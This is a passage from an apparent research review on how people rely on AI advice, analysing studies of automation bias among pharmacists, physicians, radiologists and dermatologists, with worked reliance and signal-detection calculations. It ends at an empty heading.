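In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how much better the pharmacist could have done with the information she had, which Schemmer's ratios do not show. They begin with a contradiction in the traditional view, which also appears in the invented example. The pharmacist gets 80 of the 100 cases right with the software's help, while the software alone would get 85, so she would do better to follow it more. But on the traditional count she makes 11 errors of overreliance and 9 of underreliance, which suggests that she should follow it less.

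Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The pharmacist goes with the AI in 27 of 40 disagreements, so her reliance level is 67.5%. Under their definition, a person over-relies when her reliance level is higher than the best possible level. This describes her overall rate, whereas elsewhere in this report overreliance means accepting a particular piece of wrong advice.

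To find the best possible level, we need to know what she could have used to choose between her own answer and the software's. Suppose that 27 of the 40 disagreements concern adults, and that the software is right in 25 of these and she is right in 2. The other 13 concern newborns, and here the software is right in 5 and she is right in 8. Guo and colleagues compare four results:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Always following the software gives 30 right answers out of 40.
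- The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person would achieve, knowing these odds but not the answers. She would follow the software for adults and her own judgement for newborns, and get 33 right.
- The restricted benchmark is the best result open to a rational person who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the real person's own result.

The gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted benchmark and the real result is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark to compare different experiments, but numbers of cases are easier to follow here. The table adds the colleague who always approves, assuming he starts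 with the same 40 answers.

| | Follows the software | Right answers | Restricted benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 27 of 40 times | 25 | 33 | 0 | 8 |
| Colleague | 40 of 40 times | 30 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The pharmacist follows the software exactly as often as she should, but not for the right patients. Telling her to trust it more or less would not fix this, but telling her that it is weak on newborns could help a great deal. The colleague loses 3 cases by never using his own judgement, but still does better than she does. He would no longer do better if mistakes with newborns were much more harmful, and the method lets researchers account for this by giving some errors more weight than others.

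Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had not improved results further because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

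In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by adding human judgement. Such an experiment can show whether people follow a superior system, but it is a poor test of whether they can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews or patients. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each case's outcome as if a rational person could have foreseen it, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases and used a more cautious estimate. The method also requires a record of the person's answer before they saw the advice, which ordinary work rarely produces.

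### Clinicians who trusted wrong advice less but often accepted it

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both trust and reliance in 68 clinicians (59 registered nurses and 9 physicians). Each read 21 vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients, together with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

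For each vignette, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after giving their decision and ratings. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 otherwise.

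Wrong recommendations received trust scores about 0.77 points lower than right ones, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, position and other factors. Yet participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680).

Choudhury and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the clinicians sensed the errors and accepted them anyway. If each clinician accepted every recommendation she trusted above a certain level, the clinicians could trust wrong recommendations less on average and still accept half of them. Both findings could then hold without anybody acting against her own doubts.

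Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to AI recommendations, it assumes that each one makes an impression on the clinician, from very poor to very convincing. Right recommendations tend to make better impressions than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The clinician accepts any recommendation whose impression is above her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, and her bias is where she sets the threshold.

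We can calculate both from the rates at which the clinicians accepted advice. The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

sensitivity = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted) = z(0.835) − z(0.500) ≈ 0.98

bias = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)] ≈ −0.49

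A sensitivity of 0 would mean the clinicians could not tell right advice from wrong at all. At 0.98, the average right recommendation seemed better to them than the average wrong one by about one standard deviation, so the two kinds overlapped a lot. The negative bias means they tended to accept recommendations.

If they had kept the same sensitivity but used a neutral threshold, they would have accepted about 31% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, but rejected about 31% of the right ones instead of 16%. This would have raised their share of correct decisions only from 66% to about 69%. To accept no more than 10% of the wrong recommendations, they would have had to reject about 62% of the right ones. Most of their errors therefore came from difficulty telling good advice from bad, much as in the law school questions, and greater suspicion alone would have helped little. These figures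 pool all 68 people, who probably had different thresholds, so they may somewhat understate a typical individual's sensitivity.

Participants who said at the start that they wanted to use AI in their practice gave individual recommendations higher trust scores. General trust in AI did not clearly predict higher scores once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Participants trusted recommendations less when they found the case difficult. They also tended to trust a recommendation more if they had trusted the one before it, though this may only mean that some people give higher ratings throughout.

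The order of right and wrong advice, or at least the choice of cases, also mattered. Each half of the participants saw a different series of vignettes, and both series began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In one series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four vignettes and fell to 3.56 at the first error, before participants were told it was an error. Even so, 16 of the 34 participants in that series accepted the first wrong recommendation, as did 12 of 34 in the other series. Trust declined over the whole session in the first series but not in the second, so the study doesn't establish a general rule about how trust changes with experience.

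Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from it:

- Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently verified their professional credentials. Of the 113 people who took the survey, the researchers analysed 68, and they could not say how many of the rest were ineligible and how many had left it incomplete.
- Nurses do not usually make all the diagnoses in primary care, so the task did not match the normal work of most participants. GPT-4 helped to draft the cases from a 2010 textbook, and only one physician reviewed them.
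- Each series had a fixed order, so some of the difference between right and wrong advice may come from the particular cases.
- In the series with a 45-second limit, 50 decisions were missing, and the researchers counted them as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (52%) and rejected 86 of 654 right ones (13%). Sensitivity then rises to about 1.08 and bias moves to about −0.58, so the general picture stays the same.

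The AI was also right only 48% of the time, which would be terrible for a system in actual use. Accepting more of the advice makes more sense when the system is better. If the AI were right 94% of the time and clinicians accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study, they would decide correctly in about 815 of 1,000 cases, while someone who accepted everything would be right in 940. Clinicians would probably accept more advice once they saw how good the system was, but they might then also catch fewer of its 60 errors. Küper and colleagues, whose 2025 study Choudhury and colleagues cite, found the opposite tendency in 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgement.

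Choudhury and colleagues also did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. A nurse who accepted a wrong recommendation may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, already had the same wrong one in mind, or had no idea. Schemmer's ratios and Guo's two losses both depend on that initial diagnosis. Participants could not accept part of a recommendation or wait for another test, although Sivaraman and colleagues found in 2023 that intensive care clinicians often responded to an AI's treatment advice in these ways.

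## Experiments on what makes AI advice believable

The clinicians who judged an LLM's recommendations found the right ones more convincing than the wrong ones, but the difference was too small for them to tell the two apart reliably. To find out what else makes advice convincing, researchers give different people the same advice with one feature changed, such as its source or whether a warning appears beside it.

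A feature that makes advice believable, such as fluent prose or a source label, helps a reader judge the advice only if it appears more often in right advice than in wrong advice, or the reverse. When two groups read the same advice under different source labels, its accuracy is the same for both, so any difference in belief comes from the label. The label may still be a good guide outside the experiment if the sources differ in quality.

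### Who gives the advice

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 American adults to read conversations in which a fictional woman sought health advice. In one, she asked about eating eggs while trying to lower her cholesterol. In another, she was deciding whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some participants read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, some that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it came from ChatGPT. The advice was the same under every label. The researchers had drafted all the conversations with ChatGPT and then edited them.

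Participants gave the human nurse's advice an average credibility of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The difference between the two AI sources could be due to chance. The source label was unrelated to the quality of the advice in this experiment, though it may be sensible to believe nurses more in general because they have training and a licence to lose. The label may have less effect in ordinary reading, because Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not correctly identify the source when asked.

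The AI nurse's specialist label gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. This is a little surprising, because Tseng and Fogg described an older experiment in which people found a "specialist" technology more credible than a "generalist" one. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may benefit from being familiar, and that participants might have cared more about specialisation if they had seen both sources side by side. Lawyers may therefore not find a product more credible just because its vendor calls it legal AI.

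The label did matter to people who doubt doctors and feel able to manage their own health. The more strongly participants held these views, the more competent they rated the AI nurse (r = 0.18), but there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. The correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings and comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers are now trying to repeat.

In an experiment in Germany in February 2024, people also found information more credible when it came from a human expert. The 1,059 participants read the same facts about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot or from a human scientist. They rated the scientist's information 5.38 out of 7 for credibility and the chatbot's 4.96. They also considered the scientist more objective. The researchers had expected the chatbot to be rated more credible, on the theory that people see machines as free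 of personal bias.

The German researchers also varied how they presented the text. Half the participants saw it appear gradually, with typing indicators, and the others saw it all at once under headings. People found the gradual version more objective and credible, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist, although both versions contained the same facts.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

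Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. The intuitive advice was to cut saturated fat to lower cholesterol, and to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. The counterintuitive advice was to eat full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates, and to treat the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers describe both kinds as accurate, but participants rated the intuitive advice 3.46 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12.

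They conclude that the content of advice matters more than its source. This is true of participants' answers about whether the person should follow the advice. On a four-point scale, intuitive advice scored 0.28 points higher than counterintuitive advice, while the human nurse scored only about 0.15 points higher than the AI sources. But source and content affected credibility about equally.

The credibility gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.20 points for the diet question and 0.48 for the chest discomfort question. Landrum and colleagues had predicted that surprising advice would lose more credibility when the stakes were high. But in the chest case the surprising advice was also less cautious. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room usually does much less harm than staying at home with a heart attack, so some participants may have marked the advice down for being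 risky more than for being surprising.

In Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026), an article about the study, Landrum calls the preference for intuitive advice a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. This is plausible, but the researchers classified advice as intuitive based on what people commonly expect, not on what each participant believed. A third scenario, about a woman considering freezing her eggs, tests this more directly. Participants found advice with a conservative slant less credible than neutral advice (3.06 against 3.42). If they were favouring advice that matched their politics, their ratings should have varied with how they voted, but there was no clear difference. However, the slant was subtle, and the typical participant saw no political bias in any version.

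People are likely to believe advice that fits what they already think, because they have their own reasons for the conclusion and the advice seems to confirm them. They also expect a check to find nothing, so checking looks like a waste of time. Accepting such advice unchecked is often sensible for a knowledgeable person. In the earlier invented example, where the pharmacist and the software make independent errors, both are wrong in only 9 of the 808 cases where they agree, but the software is wrong in 51 of the 192 cases where they disagree. She therefore does well to spend her time on the recommendations that surprise her.

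But the pharmacist and the software may make the same mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated guideline. Suppose each is right as often as before, but both are now wrong in the same 30 cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 808 cases | 850 cases |
| Software wrong when they agree | 9 (1.1%) | 30 (3.5%) |
| They disagree | 192 cases | 150 cases |
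| Software wrong when they disagree | 51 (27%) | 30 (20%) |

Half of the software's errors are now in recommendations that she expected. If she checks only the recommendations that surprise her, she will miss all 30 of these errors without any sign that she has. Advice that matches a person's expectations is still more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how much she knows and how different her mistakes are from the AI's. Someone with only a vague idea of how dietary fat affects cholesterol learns very little from finding the advice surprising.

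Landrum suggests in Dolan's article that AI systems should explain good advice that people will find surprising, especially when the stakes are high. She also wonders whether people would be persuaded by the content of the explanation or merely by being given one. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people were more likely to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if they were given a reason, even an empty one. If AI explanations work the same way, they would make wrong advice more believable too.

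### How confident the AI seems

People often decide how much to believe a colleague by how sure she seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments on whether people judge AI systems the same way. They mainly measured how confident an AI seemed to people, which is different from how accurate people thought it was.

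In the first experiment, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants estimated how confident the person or robot had been, from 0 to 100. Colombatto and Fleming had generated both sets of choices in the same way, so neither the person nor the robot was more accurate or faster. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more competent and more trustworthy.

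The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and changed only the name, with a "computer algorithm" scoring 57 and a person 48. It was smaller when the question was which of two countries had more people (63 against 59), and there was no clear overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. People may think computers are good at spotting patterns but not at reading faces, and so expect them to be more confident about patterns.

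Another of the experiments tested reliance by having 52 participants choose a patch, see what a computer algorithm or another participant had chosen, and then decide whether to change their answer. When the advice disagreed with their choice, participants switched about 30% of the time. They switched more often when the advice came from the computer, although its advice was no more accurate.

Here people were more willing to follow advice labeled as coming from a computer, whereas Landrum and colleagues found that people believed a human nurse more than an AI. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the nurse was a licensed professional giving health advice, while the human in this study was an anonymous member of the public looking at blurry pictures. A pharmacist might similarly prefer a senior colleague's advice to the software's, and the software's to a new trainee's.

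Colombatto and Fleming tested where the impression of confidence comes from by showing participants two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and telling them after each choice whether it was correct. They then made both algorithms 65% accurate and stopped giving this feedback. Participants still thought the algorithm that had been more accurate was slightly more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). Professionals may likewise keep their impression of their software after an update makes it worse.

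Participants also took fast answers as a sign of confidence, more so with the robot than with the person. The response times in that experiment were modelled on real people's, so they could partly reflect how hard a choice had been. A chatbot's speed may instead depend on how busy its servers are. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot seem more thoughtful and useful. A chatbot might therefore gain credibility by answering quickly or by pausing, whether or not its answer is right.

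An AI can also state its confidence, but this helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that low, badly calibrated confidence led users to reject even accurate suggestions.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

ChatGPT has carried a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. In October 2023, the German researchers tested a similar warning on 508 adults, who imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. All read the same conversation with a fictional chatbot, but half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

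The warning did not clearly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. They saw it as slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Participants' general attitude to chatbots was much more strongly associated with their ratings.

Many people may not have taken in the warning, since 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources. But excluding these participants from the analysis did not change the result. Alternatively, the warning may have been too general. It told people that the chatbot might be wrong, which many probably knew already, but gave them no reason to doubt any specific claim the chatbot had made about sunscreen.

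A general warning appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help people tell them apart. The information about sunscreen was correct, so participants made no mistake by ignoring the warning. A notice that flagged a specific doubtful claim could help more, if flagged claims were wrong more often than the others.

The researchers measured only what people thought of the chatbot and its information. They did not record whether anyone checked that information, so the experiment cannot show whether a notice like ChatGPT's, which also asks people to check, gets them to do so.

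### After a person's own approach has failed

People who are sure of their own approach tend to dismiss advice that contradicts it, but may be less dismissive once that approach has failed. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) tested this in three experiments with number puzzles. In the first experiment, participants solved two easy puzzles in which the numbers kept rising, then a third that they could solve the same way. The researchers told half of them that their third answer was right and the other half that it was wrong, regardless of what they had written.

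The fourth puzzle was to fill the gaps in 4, 12, __, 28, __. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36. Some participants could open a suggestion from an AI tool that, according to the researchers, had been 70% accurate in earlier tests. The tool proposed 40 and 36, which break the rising pattern, although a more complicated rule can produce them.

Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, about 27 accepted it, and only 3 of them could explain it. The odds of accepting it were about three times as high among people who had just been told they were wrong. People who had been told they were right were more likely to reject it at once.

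Accepting the suggestion without understanding it could be reasonable. The researchers had said they would halve the bonus for a right answer without an explanation, so someone who believed the 70% figure could expect 35% of the full bonus by accepting. Her own method was the better bet only if she thought it had more than a 35% chance of being right, and she had just been told that it had failed.

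In the second experiment, 50 master's students worked on the puzzles while thinking aloud. Eleven accepted the AI's suggestion, and seven of these spent all their remaining time trying to justify it instead of looking for their own answer. One described having to "focus on justifying the artificial intelligence's answer". The researchers call this problematization pivoting, meaning that the person replaces the original problem with that of explaining the AI's answer. The other 39 students rejected the suggestion, most after a real effort to understand it.

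The researchers say people accept a suggestion blindly when they accept it without being able to explain it, which is different from accepting it without checking. Six of the students accepted the suggestion blindly in this sense, but only one did so immediately. The other five tried to make sense of it, failed, and accepted it anyway. They had looked for reasons to believe the AI was right, which is a poor way to find its mistakes.

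In the third experiment, the researchers told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong, and then gave them different kinds of help with the fourth puzzle.

| AI suggestion for the gaps | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44, which fit a rising pattern | 90% | 88 seconds |
| 40 and 36, which fit a more complicated pattern | 100% | 107 seconds |
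| 48 and 36, which fit no valid pattern | 65% | 118 seconds |

The wrong suggestion led people to give fewer right answers and take longer than people who had no help. The researchers call it "absurd", but it differs from a valid suggestion by a single number, so the error would have been hard to spot at a glance.

IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a short account from di Prisco's business school, goes further and reports that blind reliance is even stronger when the AI's output is clearly wrong or absurd. The evidence for this is weak. Participants were more likely to accept the wrong suggestion without an explanation than the one that fitted a rising pattern, but the difference was statistically clear only after the researchers adjusted for personality, trust in AI and other characteristics. The wrong suggestion also had no valid explanation, so nobody could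 have accepted it with one. Counting all acceptances, participants seem to have accepted the wrong suggestion somewhat less often than the other, although that difference could be due to chance.

Someone whose own method fails has reason to doubt it, but no direct evidence about the AI. A pharmacist whose usual reasoning fails because she is tired may well be right to rely more on the software, but if it fails because the patient has a rare condition, the software may also perform poorly. As di Prisco and Dello Russo point out, people and AI systems often do badly on the same cases, so she may be most ready to accept the software's advice when it is least reliable.

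### Ratings by the public and decisions at work

Almost all these participants were members of the public or students, and none were doing their own jobs. Professionals might respond differently to the same cues. An experienced pharmacist knows much more about doses than most people know about cholesterol, so a surprising recommendation gives her a better reason to double-check. She may also be more confident in her own judgement, and so quicker to reject good advice that contradicts it.

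Most of the experiments also recorded only ratings, not whether people would check the advice or follow it. The advice-taking experiment and the number puzzles showed whether people accepted advice, but participants couldn't look up the answer in either one.

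## Experiments that give professionals wrong advice

Professionals know more than the public about the subject of the advice they receive, so they have a better chance of noticing when it is wrong. Researchers test whether they do by planting errors in the advice of a real or simulated AI system and counting how many the professionals miss.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published it in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

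Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each one, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), as well as conventional medical sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and sensible next steps.

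Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the first group, those who consulted it were right about half the time when its advice was wrong. Both figures are rough, since a physician who caught one error may have become suspicious of correct advice too. But they suggest that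 many physicians resisted the errors, which the averages do not show.

The course did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or the course might have made its graduates more willing to use ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group right advice and others wrong advice. Both kinds are needed because training might also help physicians get more out of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that it does. Qazi's team has since tested whether small design changes help AI-trained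 physicians resist errors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

### Persuasion or blind trust

The trial aimed to measure automation bias among physicians, according to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also harms a physician's reasoning, so the lower scores do not necessarily show automation bias.

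In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Changing one's mind because of wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 70% chance that her patient has a blood clot in the lung and a 30% chance that it is pneumonia. ChatGPT's answer is pneumonia, and she believes that it is right in 90% of such cases. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia rise from 30:70 to 270:70, a probability of 79%, and she changes her diagnosis. If she believed that ChatGPT was right in only 60% of such cases, the probability would rise to 39% and she would keep her own diagnosis, whereas a physician who trusted ChatGPT blindly would switch in both cases.

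In the trial, a physician who switched for the first of these reasons would look the same as one who trusted ChatGPT blindly. Additional groups of participants could help tell the two apart.

| Extra group | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No advice | How much of the gap comes from harm by wrong advice, and how much from help by right advice |
| The same wrong advice from a human colleague | Whether physicians defer more to a machine than to a person |
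| The same wrong advice, with notice that the AI is right only 60% of the time | Whether physicians rely less on a source they know to be weak |
| The same wrong advice, with a test result that contradicts it | Whether contrary evidence makes physicians drop the advice |

The group without advice matters because ChatGPT may have raised the first group's scores. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include such a group. Its 50 American physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4, an earlier model, and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If good advice helped Qazi's physicians as little, the wrong advice caused nearly all of the gap between the two groups. If good advice raised scores by 6 points, the second group missed that help on only three of its six vignettes, which would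 explain 3 points, or about a quarter, of the unadjusted gap.

A group that received advice from a human colleague would address Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection most directly. If physicians followed the colleague's errors as often as the AI's, the problem would not be specific to machines. This would not rule out blind trust, because people can also accept a colleague's word blindly. We would learn more about blind trust from the last two groups in the table, which test whether physicians respond to the source's reliability and to contrary evidence. It would also help to record whether physicians looked anything up before accepting the advice.

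### Who does better alone

How physicians should treat advice also depends on how good they and the AI are at the task. A physician who is much better than the AI at some kind of case should seldom defer to it. If the AI is much better and she cannot tell when it is wrong, she should usually accept its answer. When each is better at different cases, they can do better together than either would alone, but only if she knows which cases each is better at. When both are poor, she needs another test or a specialist, because neither accepting nor rejecting the AI's advice will help much.

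In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, so the physicians who had access to it would have done far better by following it. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, as described by Medical Economics, argues more generally that people who step in to correct AI's errors are likely to make the results worse where AI alone is consistently better than people alone.

As in Choudhury's study, the planted errors made the AI much less accurate than usual. Qazi's trial can therefore show how wrong advice affects physicians, but not whether their general approach to ChatGPT is bad.

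### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) came closer to testing blind trust by giving physicians evidence that the AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

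In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients with the high label but 56% of those with the low label. On average, each physician left about 13 low-label patients untreated, and the drug would have cured six or seven of them. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the high-label patients and 37% of the low-label patients.

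Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Rating for high-label patients | Rating for low-label patients | Right answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug that did nothing | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

These ratings are better evidence of blind trust than the treatment decisions, because physicians rated the drug after seeing all 60 outcomes. The treatment rates cover the whole session, so a physician who followed the labels only at first would still have treated the two groups differently.

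The outcomes were strong evidence about the labels only if a physician compared patients who had received the same treatment. In the first experiment, an average physician would have seen about 65% of her high-label patients recover and 48% of her low-label ones, which seems to confirm the labels. The gap arose only because she had given the drug to a larger share of the high-label patients. Among the patients she treated, about 70% recovered in each group.

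Suppose she expected 85% of treated high-label patients and 55% of treated low-label patients to recover if the labels were right. Her results, from about 27 and 17 treated patients, are roughly 15 times as likely if the labels are worthless as if they are right. Seeing them should have lowered her confidence in the labels to about 37% if she started out 90% sure, or about 87% if she started out 99% sure.

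So a physician who still believed the labels had either been almost certain of them from the start or had not made full use of the outcomes. Physicians could have had some reason to be almost certain. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed that someone had. They also note that most physicians learn to follow tested classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. A version of the study that called the AI experimental would show whether physicians then paid more attention to their patients.

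The experiments also do not show that physicians defer to AI in particular. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to an AI. Some physicians may also have made an error unrelated to the labels, by rating how often treated patients recovered and ignoring how many recovered without the drug. The ratings for high-label patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients.

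In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more favourable attitude to AI in general, did not clearly follow its labels more. A questionnaire would therefore have been a poor way to identify the physicians who relied on the labels most.

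The participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own profession. They had only the labels and outcomes to judge by, whereas a doctor normally knows a patient's history and other conditions. The experiment cleanly tests whether physicians learn from outcomes, but it does not reliably show how often they would make this mistake in a clinic.

### Radiologists and ten good suggestions

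The physicians in these experiments had no record of the AI's past performance to justify their trust, but an older experiment gave participants one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

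| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced readers chose the wrong category more than half the time.

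Some trust was reasonable after the first ten suggestions, at least for a radiologist who could tell that all ten were right. A standard rule of thumb for someone with no earlier opinion is to add one success and one failure to the record, which here gives an 11 in 12 chance (92%) that the next suggestion will be right. The true rate then dropped to 70%, so the first ten suggestions had misled the radiologists. The same can happen at work if a vendor demonstrates a product on easy cases.

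As in Qazi's trial, part of the difference between the two columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Sánchez adds that the suggestions did not come from a real AI, that they were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He takes the experiment as evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often they do so in routine screening.

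### Dermatologists who kept their own diagnosis

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025), doctors made the opposite mistake. The participants were 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience. Most were members of the German professional association who had answered an email and took part without pay. They each looked at 24 pictures of skin lesions and used a slider to say how likely each lesion was to be malignant. They then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

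The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases on their own and 64.9% after seeing the AI's advice. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have been right in 79%.

When dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time (487 of 569). They therefore abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time, more often than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice. The scoring may partly explain this. Küper counted positions near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a small move towards the AI could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a dermatologist who started on the wrong side had to move much further to be right. Dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice when reliance was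 measured by how far they moved the slider relative to the gap between their answer and the AI's. Neither measure suggests that they were good at telling right advice from wrong.

The dermatologists answered before seeing the advice, so this study has the baseline that Dratsch's results lack. When the AI was wrong, their final answers were right in only 44% of cases, about the same as for the very experienced radiologists. But their initial answers had been right in only 51% of those cases, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by just 7 percentage points.

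Dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed its correct advice more often, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers. Differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

### What expertise changes

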